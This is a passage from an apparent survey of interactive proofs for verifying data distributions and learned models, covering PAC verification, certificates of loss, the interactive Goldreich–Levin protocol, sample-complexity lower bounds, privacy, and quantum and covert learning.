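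Another extension lets the verifier check that D is far from a given class of distributions, provided the class is easy to learn. One such class is the *monotone* distributions, whose probabilities never increase from one element to the next and which take on the order of log k samples to learn. The verifier first learns a distribution that fits D about as well as the best distribution in the class. If this fit is far from the class, the verifier accepts. Otherwise it runs the guessing protocol with the fit in place of the uniform distribution, because a D that is far from the class must also be far from a fit that is close to the class. Verifying that D *is* monotone still takes about √k samples, since the uniform distribution is monotone.

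A known conversion reverses such claims when the distributions are given as circuits that produce samples from random bits. It turns a pair of distributions that are far apart into a pair that are close together, and vice versa. If it worked as efficiently with samples alone, a prover could turn a claim of uniformity into a claim of farness and prove it with very few samples. The simulation argument rules this out, so Canonne and colleagues conclude that one step of the conversion, from comparing entropies to comparing distances, takes at least on the order of √k samples when the verifier has no circuit.

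### Provers with incomplete knowledge

The honest prover in the guessing protocol knows D completely, but a real company has only a finite dataset. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum independently studied proofs of farness in which the verifier has far fewer than √k samples, too few to test the claim alone, and the prover has far fewer than k, too few to learn D. They showed that either party can use fewer samples if the other uses more.

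To see why this is possible in a simple case, suppose again that D is uniform on half of a million elements. The verifier sends 100 elements at a time, drawing either all of them from D or all of them uniformly, and the prover compares them with 100,000 samples of its own. It expects about 20 matches if the elements came from D and 10 if they were uniform. Guessing D whenever there are at least 15 matches is right about 90% of the time. If D is exactly uniform, the 100 elements contain no information about the coin, and the prover is still right only half the time. If D is only close to uniform, sending 100 elements together would also magnify the small difference, so the verifier has to be more careful. The protocol of Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum distinguishes identical distributions from ε-far ones.

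Canonne and colleagues considered another kind of incomplete knowledge, in which two competing sellers, Merlin and Nimue, each know only their own distribution, p or q. The sellers want to convince a buyer that their datasets differ enough to be worth buying together. A buyer working alone would need at least on the order of k^(2/3) samples from one of the distributions.

In the protocol, the buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an element from p or q, and sends the element to both sellers. Merlin replies with the element's approximate probability under p, and Nimue with its approximate probability under q. The buyer guesses that the element came from the distribution that makes it more likely, and accepts if this guess matches the coin. If p = q, the element is equally likely to have come from either, so the guess is right half the time whatever the sellers reply, even if they work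 together. If the distributions differ, the guess is right more often, and a constant number of rounds is enough to tell the two cases apart.

### What each side reveals

Herman and Rothblum's protocols give the buyer the entire histogram of the seller's data, so they are far from zero-knowledge. Canonne and colleagues call a proof about a distribution zero-knowledge only if the buyer could have produced a realistic record of the conversation without the seller, using about as many samples as the buyer gets in the protocol.

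The basic guessing protocol doesn't quite meet this standard. When a prover that is right 75% of the time guesses wrong, the verifier learns that D favours an element the verifier drew from the uniform distribution. If the prover were always right, its answer would only repeat the result of the verifier's own coin toss.

To prevent this, the verifier first combines several samples into one using a known method called *polarization*. Polarization moves distributions that are far apart to a distance of almost 1 and distributions that are close together to a distance of almost 0. The honest prover's guesses are then almost always right. The method works only if the distance that counts as close is below the square of the distance that counts as far. For example, if distributions count as far apart at a distance of 0.5, the distance that counts as close must be less than 0.25.

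The guarantee also assumes that the verifier follows the protocol. In the basic version, a dishonest buyer could send an element it chose itself and learn whether that element is more common in D than in uniform data. Whether a general method can protect sellers from such buyers is an open problem.

With two sellers, each learns about the other's data only from the elements it receives. The buyer learns the approximate probabilities of those elements. Canonne and colleagues found a version that reveals nothing more to an honest buyer, but it works only if the two datasets have no elements in common.

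The verifier's samples may be sensitive too. A hospital that wants to verify a claim about a disease might not want to send patients' records to an untrusted prover. Du and colleagues studied verification under *differential privacy*, which limits how much the conversation can depend on any one record. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any set of possible conversations by at most a factor of e^η, plus a small additional probability δ, so a smaller η means stricter privacy.

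Strict privacy can remove the advantage of secret coins. Du and colleagues proved that this happens in protocols with one question and one answer when η is at most about 1/√s, where s is the number of samples, and δ is very small. With 1,000 samples, that limit on η is about 0.03, which lets one record change a probability by about 3%. The verifier's message then depends so little on its samples that a prover who knows D can work out a message the verifier was likely to send. A public random string can replace the real message, so the limits on public-coin protocols apply.

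Secret coins do help when η is at least on the order of log s. For 1,000 samples, log s is about 7. An η that large allows one record to change a probability by a factor of about 1,000, which leaves almost no privacy. Du and colleagues showed that, between these two extremes, secret coins also don't help if the verifier randomises each sample separately before sending it, with an η of at most about 1/√(log s).

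Public-coin protocols can be private with moderately more samples, because their messages don't depend on the samples and only the final verdict can leak anything. A general method multiplies the number of samples by at most about 1/η, and Du and colleagues found a method for Herman's protocol that needs fewer. They also gave a private one-message proof that the features of a dataset are independent, the opposite of the claim in the age and diagnosis example. They also claimed results on private arguments but withdrew them in November 2026 after finding an error.

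## 2021: Verifying that a hypothesis is nearly the best in its class

A test score can't show the buyer of a trained model that no rule in the class does much better on the data distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PAC verification to check such claims in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020 and presented at a conference in 2021. Unlike Chiesa and Gur, they wanted the honest prover to learn from a feasible amount of data.

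### The definition

A verifier V and a prover P each have their own source of data about an unknown distribution D. In the simplest case, both sources provide random examples. In another, P can make membership queries while V only receives random examples. They exchange messages, and then V either outputs a hypothesis or rejects.

A hypothesis class H is *α-PAC verifiable*, for a number α of at least 1, if there are a verifier V and an honest prover P* that meet two conditions for every distribution in a stated family and for all positive ε and δ:

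- *Completeness*: after questioning P*, V outputs a hypothesis h with L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- *Soundness*: after questioning any prover, V outputs a hypothesis h with L(h) > α·L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

With α = 1, the hypothesis has to meet the same standard as in agnostic PAC learning. With α = 2, V may accept a hypothesis that is wrong 30% of the time even if the best one in the class is wrong only 15%. V can output a hypothesis that P proposed or build one from P's answers. Verification is *proper* if every hypothesis V outputs is in the class.

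Both V and P* must be efficient in time and in data. Gur and colleagues later showed that the definition becomes trivial if the honest prover may be inefficient, because a constant number of labelled examples is then enough to verify any class of yes-or-no functions.

### Why the best loss is hard to certify

By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random examples are enough to estimate one rule's loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, as long as the rule was chosen before the examples.

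The same method doesn't work for L(H), the loss of the best rule in the class. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the class is flexible enough to label the verifier's 738 inputs in every possible way. Some rule in the class then fits all 738 labels, so the lowest error on the sample is 0%. But every rule is wrong half the time on fresh examples, so L(H) is 50%.

A prover can easily show that L(H) is low by naming one rule with a low loss, but to show that L(H) is high, it has to show that every rule in the class has a high loss.

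Goldwasser and colleagues point out that scientists often make claims of this second kind. They imagine a study that finds more cases of a certain cancer among accordion players. Other researchers can check the correlation with few new participants. But accordion players may have more cases only because they are older, so the researchers also have to claim that no rule with more weight on age and less on the accordion predicts the cancer better. Similarly, claiming that no genetic variant on a chromosome is associated with a disease means claiming that a rule that ignores those variants is nearly the best in its class. PAC verification might let others check such claims with less data than it takes to repeat the study. In the first version of the paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also suggested that an interactive proof could show that an AI system's design matches human wishes before anyone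 switches it on, but they left this out of the revision.

### A certificate of loss

For some classes, the prover can send a short *certificate of loss*, which shows that every rule in the class must make at least a certain number of errors. The simplest such class contains the rules that predict 0 below a cut-off and 1 above it, for inputs between 0 and 1.

Suppose that 10% of examples have an input below 0.4 and the label 1, and another 10% have an input above 0.6 and the label 0. A cut-off at 0.4 or higher gets the whole first group wrong, and a lower cut-off gets the whole second group wrong, so every rule in the class has a loss of at least 10%. The prover only has to send the points 0.4 and 0.6 and the claimed 10%, and the verifier estimates how common each group is.

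The certificate can underestimate the true loss by up to a factor of two. If the inputs are uniform and the labels are coin tosses, every cut-off is wrong half the time. But the best certificate puts both points at 0.5, which gives two groups of 25% each, so it proves only that the loss is at least 25%.

For a single cut-off, the verifier needs about as many examples to check the certificate as to learn the best rule itself. Checking takes fewer examples than learning for a larger class, in which inputs range from 0 to d and a rule has a separate cut-off in each of the d unit intervals. This class has VC dimension d, so learning it takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

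A certificate for this class consists of a pair of points and a claimed loss for every interval. With d = 10,000, it describes 20,000 groups of examples, and estimating how common each group is would take at least on the order of 10,000 examples. But if all the remaining examples count as one more group, the claims fully describe a distribution over 20,001 groups, and the verifier only has to test whether its own examples fit that distribution. As with Chiesa and Gur's one-message proof, the number of examples this takes grows roughly as the square root of the number of groups, which is about 140 here.

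The proof is a single message containing a hypothesis, a certificate and a number ℓ. The certificate is meant to prove that every hypothesis in the class has a loss of at least ℓ. The verifier checks that the certificate is valid and that the proposed hypothesis has a loss of at most about 2ℓ. Together, these show that its loss is at most about twice the lowest possible in the class, so α is 2. If the million-dollar model in Shafer's example were 80% accurate and came from a class with such certificates, its buyer would learn that no rule in the class is more than about 90% accurate. The buyer could then rule out that the seller stopped at 80% when 95% was possible, but not when 88% was possible.

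Verification needs fewer examples because of the prover, not because of this lower standard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a learner without a prover needs at least on the order of d/log d examples even to come within a factor of two of the best loss. The same bound applies to estimating the best loss without a prover. Their proof turns any distribution over d elements into labelled data whose best loss is s/(2d), where s is the distribution's support size. Anyone who could estimate the loss from fewer examples could also estimate the support size from fewer samples than that task is known to require.

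The saving may be hard to achieve in practice. For a fixed δ, the verifier's sample bound is on the order of √d · log d/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε is 0.1. Ignoring constants, verification at that accuracy needs fewer examples than learning only when d is at least in the tens of billions. Goldwasser and colleagues believe a better test could replace ε⁶ with ε². The honest prover also needs more data than a learner, on the order of d³/ε⁴ examples up to logarithmic factors, because it has to get all d parts of the certificate right.

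### Hiding known labels among the questions

A prover can also help a verifier that can't choose its own examples. The simplest method works when unlabelled inputs are easy to get, every input has one fixed label, and the prover can look up any label. The verifier mixes a few inputs whose labels it already knows with many unlabelled ones, shuffles them and asks the prover for all the labels. It rejects if the prover gets any of the known labels wrong.

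For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 148 known labels are enough, whatever the VC dimension. A prover that mislabels more than 2.5% of the inputs passes with probability below 2.5%. If it mislabels fewer, the rule that best fits its labels is still within ε of the best in the class.

This method lets the verifier run any algorithm that learns from random examples. But for some classes, the only known efficient algorithms choose their own inputs, and the prover might then be able to pick out the verifier's random examples among the questions. Goldwasser and colleagues solved this problem for functions with few *Fourier coefficients*.

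### Fourier coefficients

Let the inputs be strings of n bits and the labels +1 or −1. For a set S of positions, the parity χ_S(x) is +1 if x has an even number of ones in those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. The Fourier coefficients of a function f are the weights of the 2ⁿ parities in it, the same kind of weights that the backdoor defence estimates afresh. Each is an average over all inputs:

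f̂(S) = average of f(x)·χ_S(x).

A coefficient of 0.2 means that f agrees with the parity on 60% of inputs. A function is *t-sparse* if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero. Shallow decision trees are sparse in this sense.

A verifier can estimate any single coefficient to within 0.1, again with 95% confidence, from the same 738 random examples. However, 100 bits have about 10³⁰ parities, and at most 100 of these can have coefficients of size 0.1 or more, because the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Under a widely held assumption about learning parities from noisy labels, no efficient algorithm can find those few from random examples alone.

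The Goldreich–Levin algorithm uses membership queries to find the parities with large Fourier coefficients, so a prover that can make such queries could send the verifier a list of these parities. If the list includes parities with small coefficients, the verifier will notice when it estimates those coefficients. But if a dishonest prover leaves out a parity with a large coefficient, the verifier has no obvious way to tell.

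### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

In this protocol, the verifier runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm itself and the prover only answers its queries. If the labels are written as bits, with 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, the parity for S becomes ℓ(x), the sum modulo 2 of the bits of x at positions in S. Let eᵢ be the string whose only 1 is in position i, and let ⊕ denote bitwise addition modulo 2. Then x ⊕ eᵢ is x with bit i flipped. The flip changes the parity exactly when i is in S, so ℓ(x ⊕ eᵢ) ⊕ ℓ(x) is 1 if i is in S and 0 if it isn't.

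The verifier doesn't know ℓ, but if the coefficient for S is large and positive, f agrees with ℓ on noticeably more than half of all inputs. The algorithm uses f for ℓ(x ⊕ eᵢ) and guesses ℓ(x). The self-corrector for linear functions would use f for both, but if f is wrong about ℓ on 40% of inputs, at least one of the two values could be wrong 80% of the time. The algorithm needs few guesses because the values of ℓ at k strings determine its values at all 2ᵏ sums of those strings.

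One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier takes m random labelled examples, picks a position i* at random and flips that bit in every input. Let W be the set of all sums of the flipped strings. The verifier sends the prover a random *basis* of W, a shortest possible list of strings whose sums make up W.
2. For every x in W and every position i, the prover returns the label of x ⊕ eᵢ.
3. Flipping bit i* a second time restores the verifier's original inputs, so the prover has had to label those too. The verifier rejects if any of these labels is wrong.
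4. The verifier tries every possible guess for the values of ℓ on the basis. For each guess and each position i, it takes a majority vote of f(x ⊕ eᵢ) ⊕ ℓ(x) over all nonzero x in W. The positions where the majority is 1 form one candidate for S. The remaining positions form another, in case f mostly disagrees with the parity.

A three-bit example shows the steps, although the theorem needs much longer strings and more examples. Let f(x) = x₁ ⊕ x₃, except that f(111) is 1 instead of 0. The coefficient for {1, 3} is then 3/4, and all the others have size 1/4. The verifier has the examples 110 and 001, both with label 1. It picks position 2 and flips that bit in each example, which gives 100 and 011. W therefore consists of 000, 100, 011 and 111. The verifier sends the basis 100 and 111, and an honest prover returns the correct labels.

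One of the verifier's four guesses is that ℓ(100) = 1 and ℓ(111) = 0. It follows that ℓ(011) = 1, and the votes are:

| x | Guess for ℓ(x) | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | f(000) ⊕ 1 = 1 | f(110) ⊕ 1 = 0 | f(101) ⊕ 1 = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | f(111) ⊕ 1 = 0 | f(001) ⊕ 1 = 0 | f(010) ⊕ 1 = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | f(011) ⊕ 0 = 1 | f(101) ⊕ 0 = 0 | f(110) ⊕ 0 = 1 |
| Majority | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

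The exceptional label at 111 causes one wrong vote, but the other two outvote it. The verifier adds {1, 3} and {2} to its list. The other guesses add only {1, 2} and {3}. When the verifier estimates these four coefficients from random examples, {1, 3} has by far the largest.

A dishonest prover could try to hide {1, 3} by giving the wrong labels for 000 and 011. All four guesses would then produce only {1, 2} and {3}. The lie would succeed in this round because the verifier knows only the labels of 110 and 001.

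But the prover can't tell that from W, because a random string with one bit flipped is still random, whichever bit it was. If the verifier had picked position 1 and ended up with the same W, its examples would have been two of the strings 000, 011 and 111, and at least one would have exposed the lie. The verifier catches this prover with probability 1/3. A single honest round is usually enough to put {1, 3} on the list, so the prover has to lie in nearly every round. If the risk were 1/3 each time, it would get through 20 rounds uncaught about once in 3,300 attempts.

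In general, suppose the verifier wants to find every coefficient of size τ or more. To change the outcome of the votes, the prover has to lie about more than a fraction τ/4 of the answers for some position. The verifier picks that position with probability 1/n and then has at least a τ/4 chance of knowing the true label for an answer the prover lied about. It catches the prover with probability at least τ/(4n) per round, so about (4n/τ)·log(1/δ) rounds are enough to catch it with probability at least 1 − δ.

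After the last round, the verifier estimates the coefficient of every parity on its list and outputs the weighted sum. This sum meets the full standard (α = 1) relative to the best t-sparse function. The labels don't have to come from a sparse function, but the inputs must be uniformly random and each must have one fixed label. Because the sum takes real values instead of yes or no, the guarantee concerns the average squared error. The sum may combine far more than t parities, so the verification isn't proper.

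The protocol runs in polynomial time but isn't practical as it stands. With n = 100, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 17,300 rounds of 26 examples each. The verifier needs about 450,000 random examples to compile the list, and the proof allows for many more to estimate the coefficients. The honest prover makes over 100 trillion queries. The prover gives the verifier a kind of access to the data that it lacked, but doesn't save it any computing, because the verifier has to read all the answers. Gur and colleagues later found a version in which the number of examples the verifier needs doesn't depend on n.

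### A class for which a prover hardly helps

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed classes for which proper verification takes almost as many examples as learning. For each d, they gave a class whose VC dimension is at most on the order of d log d, but for which the verifier needs at least on the order of d examples, whatever access the prover has to the data.

There are 2d² possible inputs, and each rule in the class predicts 1 on half of them and 0 on the other half. The halves are chosen at random, and the halves of any two rules share at most three quarters of their inputs. The true label is always 1, so a rule's loss is the probability that an input falls in the half where the rule predicts 0.

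If the inputs are uniform, every rule in the class has a loss of 50%, and completeness requires the verifier to accept one of them. But the inputs might instead come only from the half where one secret rule predicts 1. That rule then has a loss of zero, and the verifier must not accept a much worse one.

As in testing uniformity, the verifier can't tell these two cases apart until its inputs begin to repeat, which takes on the order of d examples. If the verifier has far fewer examples, a cheating prover in the second case can act exactly as the honest prover would in the first. The verifier will then probably accept a rule that is mostly unrelated to the secret one.

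The result depends on the verification being proper, meaning that the verifier must output a rule from the class. A verifier that may output any rule could choose "always predict 1" and confirm with a few examples that this rule is nearly always right. More generally, if every input has one fixed label, the prover can send the labelling function, provided the prover can find and describe that function. In 2021 it was unclear how many examples improper verification requires when the same input can have different labels, a question that later lower bounds address.

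### What a verified hypothesis can still get wrong

PAC verification guarantees a low average loss relative to the class, on the distribution the verifier's examples came from. Suppose a hospital verifies a diagnostic rule with a loss of 2%, and the best rule in the class has a loss of 1.9%. The protocol accepts the rule whether its errors are spread evenly over all patients or it is wrong about every patient with a rare condition that affects 2% of patients.

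If the hospital later becomes a specialist centre and 20% of its patients have that condition, the second rule will be wrong 20% of the time. The original verification remains correct, but only for the earlier distribution of patients. Like an accuracy score, it also doesn't show whether any individual patient's diagnosis is right.

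## 2022 to 2026: Lower bounds and stronger protocols for verifying learning

For rules with d separate cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues had reduced the number of examples the verifier needs from about d to about √d. Nobody knew whether another class might require far fewer, such as about log d. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026), first circulated in 2022, ruled this out by proving that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples.

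For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, learning without a prover takes d/ε², or 400 million examples, and verification takes at least √d/ε², or 400,000. A prover can therefore reduce the number of examples the verifier needs by at most a factor of about √d, which is 1,000 here. With its constants included, the lower bound on verification is (0.005√d − 3)/ε², which is only 800 examples here and is zero or negative when d is 360,000 or less.

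The earlier lower bound by Goldwasser and colleagues was higher, close to d, but it covered only specially constructed classes and proper verification. The new bound covers every class and improper verification too. It holds even if the honest prover has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution exactly.

### Where the √d comes from

The proof considers two cases, both with d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the first, the labels are fair coin tosses, so every rule is wrong half the time. In the second, a secret rule from the class matches the label with probability 1/2 + 4ε. For ε = 0.05, this probability is 70%, so the best loss in the class is 30%.

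Suppose someone has examples from one of the two cases and wants to know which. As in the argument about uniformity, they can give the verifier these examples and play the honest prover themselves, this time using coin-toss labels that they generate. In the first case, the verifier probably outputs a hypothesis, which is wrong half the time. In the second case, soundness ensures that the verifier probably rejects or outputs a hypothesis with a loss of at most 35%. If it outputs a hypothesis, testing it on fewer than 3/ε² further examples is enough to tell the cases apart. Liam Paninski had already proved that telling them apart without a prover takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, so the verifier must use nearly that many.

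Because the rule is secret, the label of an input that occurs only once is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, so it doesn't help tell them apart. But if an input occurs twice, its two labels agree 50% of the time in the first case and 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in the second. It takes about 160 such pairs to begin to distinguish this difference of eight percentage points from chance, and with a million possible inputs, getting that many pairs takes about 18,000 examples. In general the difference is 32ε², so the number of pairs needed grows as 1/ε⁴ and the number of examples as √d/ε².

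### A protocol for unions of intervals

Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol that comes close to this bound. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule predicts 1 inside at most d intervals and 0 elsewhere. Unlike a certificate of loss, the protocol meets the full agnostic standard (α = 1). It has three steps:

1. The prover cuts the line into 12d/ε pieces that contain equal numbers of its own examples. It sends the verifier the cutting points and, for each piece, the share of all examples that lie there with each label.
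2. The verifier sorts its own examples into the same pieces and tests whether they fit the prover's description. If they don't, it rejects.
3. The verifier computes which union of d intervals has the lowest loss according to the description and outputs it.

The description leaves out where an example lies within its piece, but this hardly matters. A union of d intervals has at most 2d end points, and it makes a single prediction throughout any piece that contains none of them. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, there are 12,000 pieces, and at most 200 contain an end point. These hold about 1.7% of the examples, well within the permitted 10%.

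The test in step 2 needs about √d/ε^2.5 examples. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 1.8 million, compared with 400 million for learning.

Mutreja and Shafer suggest that a company could collect data, train a model and prove to a client with little data that the result is good. With this protocol, the amount of data the company needs would be a serious obstacle. The test reliably accepts only a very precise description, and the honest prover needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples to produce one. In the same case, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁷ examples, 400 million times as many as learning takes.

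### Comparing distributions through the rules in the class

Step 2 checks more than the verifier needs, because two distributions can differ considerably without any rule in the class having a very different loss. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, therefore measure the distance between distributions P and Q by

max over f in F of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)|,

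where F is a limited set of yes-or-no functions. If F contained every such function, this would be the total variation distance. For verification, F has one function for each rule in the class, which is 1 on the examples that the rule gets wrong. If the described distribution and the real one are close in this sense, each rule has nearly the same loss under both. The best rule for the description is then nearly the best in reality.

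This approach lowers the verifier's sample size for d intervals to √d/ε², which matches the lower bound up to constants. Bun and colleagues also used it for unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions, where the verifier needs about k^(6/7)·(log k)ⁿ examples, times a large power of 1/ε. In two dimensions, ignoring constants and ε, the logarithms cancel the reduction until k exceeds about 10²⁴. Their honest prover also receives the full distribution instead of samples, although they suspect efficient provers exist for these classes.

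They also proved a lower bound for protocols in which the honest prover must succeed only when the inputs follow a known distribution. The bound depends on *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the rules in a class can fit labels assigned by coin toss to m random inputs. If this measure exceeds 4ε and m is at least on the order of 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples.

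### Verifying the result of a particular algorithm

Many practical training algorithms are not guaranteed to find a rule close to the best in a class, even if they usually work well. A client might be satisfied with the rule such an algorithm would produce. Mutreja and Shafer therefore defined a second kind of PAC verification, in which the loss of the verifier's output must be within ε of the algorithm's average loss.

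Their protocol is for *statistical query* algorithms, which access data only through queries about what share of it has some property, such as describing a smoker over 60, and not through individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ. The verifier runs the algorithm, sends each batch of queries to the prover and checks the answers against its own examples.

The number of examples the verifier needs depends on how many groups the questions in a batch divide the data into. For s groups and a tolerance of τ, the verifier needs about √s/τ² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the questions cover every combination of the groups, answering them without a prover takes about s/τ² examples. With 10,000 groups and a tolerance of 1%, the verifier needs about one million examples instead of 100 million.

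The protocol is a poor choice for answering a few unrelated questions. Forty yes-or-no questions can divide the data into about a trillion groups, and the verifier would then need on the order of 10 billion examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than 37,000 examples are enough to answer all 40 directly to within 1%, with 95% confidence.

Analysts often choose their next question after seeing the last answer. Answering accurately then takes more examples, and the number needed for T questions can grow as √T. But once the analysis is over, the questions are fixed, and on the order of log T fresh examples are enough to check all the answers at once. An analyst could therefore let an untrusted service answer the questions. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, discovered this independently and also constructed certificates that anyone can check.

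A prover can save the user even more data if the user already knows the best achievable result. In one of Mutreja and Shafer's examples, the user sees random lines from a graph with n points and wants the smallest set of points that touches every line. Finding such a set takes on the order of n random lines. If the user knows the size of the smallest set, the prover can name a set of that size, and about 300 random lines are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 1% of lines, however large n is.

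Other researchers have applied similar methods to models that already exist. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) shows how to check estimates of how much each training example contributed to a model's output. A verifier working alone needs on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations, each of which requires retraining the model on part of the data. If a prover does most of these and the verifier repeats a few at random, the verifier needs only about 1/ε². With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is 100 evaluations instead of 1,000. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the prover also does most of the evaluations, and the verifier uses its own data to check the prover's claims.

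### Measuring Fourier coefficients before finding them

Gur and colleagues mostly studied provers that can make membership queries, which give better access to the data than the random examples the verifier receives. In their setting, each input has one fixed label.

Their first protocol finds the parities with the largest Fourier coefficients. A dishonest prover could again leave one out. The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol needs more examples to guard against this as the inputs get longer. Gur and colleagues' verifier instead begins by measuring how large the largest coefficients are, without identifying their parities.

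It first divides the 2ⁿ parities into groups. The verifier picks s random sets of positions, and a parity's group depends on whether it shares an even or an odd number of positions with each set. Ten sets, for example, give 1,024 groups. At most 1/γ² parities can have coefficients of size γ or more, so with enough groups, these parities probably all end up in different groups.

For each group, the verifier estimates the sum of the coefficients' fourth powers and takes the fourth root. The result is close to the largest coefficient in the group, because small coefficients add very little to the sum. Fourth powers work better than squares for this. A million coefficients of 0.001 have squares that add up to 1, the same as a single coefficient of 1, but their fourth powers add up to one millionth, whose fourth root is about 0.03.

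The prover then names the parities. The verifier works out which group each parity belongs to, estimates its coefficient and compares this with the group's figure. If a group has a large figure but the prover named no matching parity, the verifier knows that one is missing.

To estimate the fourth powers, the verifier chooses inputs and asks the prover for their labels. It prepares all Q questions in advance and builds them around one input whose label it already knows. Each question on its own is a uniformly random string, so the prover can't tell which one is the check. If the prover lies about a single answer, the verifier has only a 1/Q chance of detecting it, so it repeats the procedure on the order of Q times. Since Q depends on γ but not on n, the number of random examples doesn't depend on n either.

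### Circuits and functions of a few variables

The same way of hiding a known example works for AC⁰[2], a class of shallow circuits. Researchers have a learner for this class that uses membership queries, but none that uses only random examples. The learner queries blocks of inputs that agree on most bits and take every possible value on the rest. Gur and colleagues showed that the verifier can build one of these blocks around a random example without the prover noticing.

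Both the verifier and the honest prover run in quasi-polynomial time. Access to the prover probably saves the verifier time, because an agnostic learner that ran in quasi-polynomial time with random examples alone would also learn parities from noisy labels in quasi-polynomial time.

The guarantee is weak, however, because the verifier's hypothesis can have a loss up to some power of log n times the best circuit's. For inputs of 1,000 bits, log n is about 10, so even a factor of (log n)² would allow a loss of 100% when the best circuit is wrong on 1% of inputs. Gur and colleagues ask whether a protocol could achieve an additive error of ε instead of a multiplicative one. The theorem also requires uniformly random inputs.

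They did achieve this for *k-juntas*, functions that depend on only k of the n input bits. An existing test can estimate how close a function is to the nearest k-junta without finding that junta, so the verifier can use it to approximate the lowest loss in the class. The prover then names a junta, and the verifier checks that its loss is about as low.

The verifier needs 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k/ε examples, regardless of n. Learning a junta without a prover takes about k·2ᵏ·log n/ε² examples, so the prover removes only a factor of log n, which is about 20 for a million bits, and the polynomial could easily outweigh this reduction. The reduction in computing time may be more important. The running time of the honest prover's learning algorithm grows as a power of nᵏ, while the verifier's grows as a fixed power of n, although both also depend on k and ε in other ways. With 1,000 bits and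 k = 5, a junta could depend on any of about 8 trillion sets of bits.

### Provers with unlimited computing power

All these honest provers are efficient, at least compared with known learning algorithms. Gur and colleagues showed that if the honest prover doesn't have to be efficient, a single protocol works for any finite class, even if the inputs follow an unknown distribution. It begins with Goldwasser and colleagues' method of hiding known labels. The verifier mixes the inputs from (8/ε)·log(2/δ) labelled examples with many unlabelled inputs, asks the prover to label them all, and rejects if the prover gets any of the known labels wrong. The prover also names a hypothesis from the class, then uses the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to prove that no other hypothesis in the class fits its labels noticeably better.

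For ε = δ = 0.05, the verifier needs 591 labelled examples, however large the class is. In this protocol the prover searches for the best rule, which Goldwasser and colleagues' verifier had to do itself. The verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

The circuit for this proof tests every rule in the class in parallel, so it is shallow enough for the verifier to check but enormous for the prover to evaluate. If specifying a rule takes 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ rules to test. The protocol is therefore useless in practice, but it shows that PAC verification is difficult in this setting because the honest prover must be efficient.

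### Why 591 labels do not contradict the lower bound

With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, √d/ε² is 400,000, far more than 591. The difference arises because Mutreja and Shafer allow the same input to have different labels on different occasions, while Gur and colleagues don't. Unlimited computing power can't explain it, since Mutreja and Shafer's bound also applies to provers with unlimited computing power.

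When each input has one fixed label, a prover that gets a known label wrong must be lying or mistaken. In Mutreja and Shafer's second case, even a prover that knows the secret rule would disagree with 30% of the verifier's labels, because it can't predict the noise. A verifier that rejected at the first disagreement would reject every honest prover.

Their hard case is also no longer hard when the labels are fixed. The class contains a rule for every possible labeling of the d inputs, so one rule would match all the fixed labels. The best loss would then be zero, and the verifier could verify the prover's hypothesis by testing it on fresh examples.

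The two papers also count examples differently. The figure of 591 leaves out the unlabelled inputs, of which the verifier needs on the order of d/ε², or 400 million here. Unlabelled inputs may be easier to get than labels, as when a doctor has to read each scan. But access to unlabelled inputs would not help Mutreja and Shafer's verifier, because in their hard cases the inputs are uniform on a known set and the verifier can generate them itself.

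In *Refereed Learning* (2025), two provers, one of them honest, disagree about which of two models is better. The verifier can use their disagreement to look up fewer true labels, potentially only one.

### Quantum provers and untrusted intermediaries

A prover's advantage can also come from a quantum computer. In *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning*, Caro, Hinsche and colleagues (2023) considered a prover that receives quantum examples, each of which combines many labelled inputs in one quantum state. A quantum computer can use these examples to sample parities at random, drawing those with large Fourier coefficients most often. It can therefore find these parities efficiently without membership queries.

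The verifier has only an ordinary computer and random examples. It estimates the coefficient of each parity that the prover names. To detect omissions, it compares the sum of the squares of these coefficients with the approximate total for all coefficients, which must be known in advance. If the sum falls well short of that total, the prover has left something out.

A follow-up, *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024), considers a verifier that has a quantum computer but little quantum memory. For most learning problems in which quantum memory matters, exchanging ordinary messages with a better-equipped prover doesn't help this verifier. Exchanging quantum states does help for some problems.

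Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer added secrecy in 2021, in a model they called *covert learning*. Suppose a drug company orders tests on molecules through an outside laboratory. The laboratory sees every query and result, but the company doesn't want it to learn what the company is looking for or has found. Canetti and Karchmer designed learners for parities and decision trees whose queries reveal nothing to an intermediary with limited computing power. In a second version, the intermediary may also alter the results, and the learner uses some random examples of its own to detect this.

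Their method assumes that learning parities from noisy labels is hard. In PAC verification, a prover helps the verifier overcome this difficulty, but here the difficulty keeps the learner's queries secret. Later work removed the assumption by dividing the queries among several servers. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) found ways to avoid it with only one source of quantum data.

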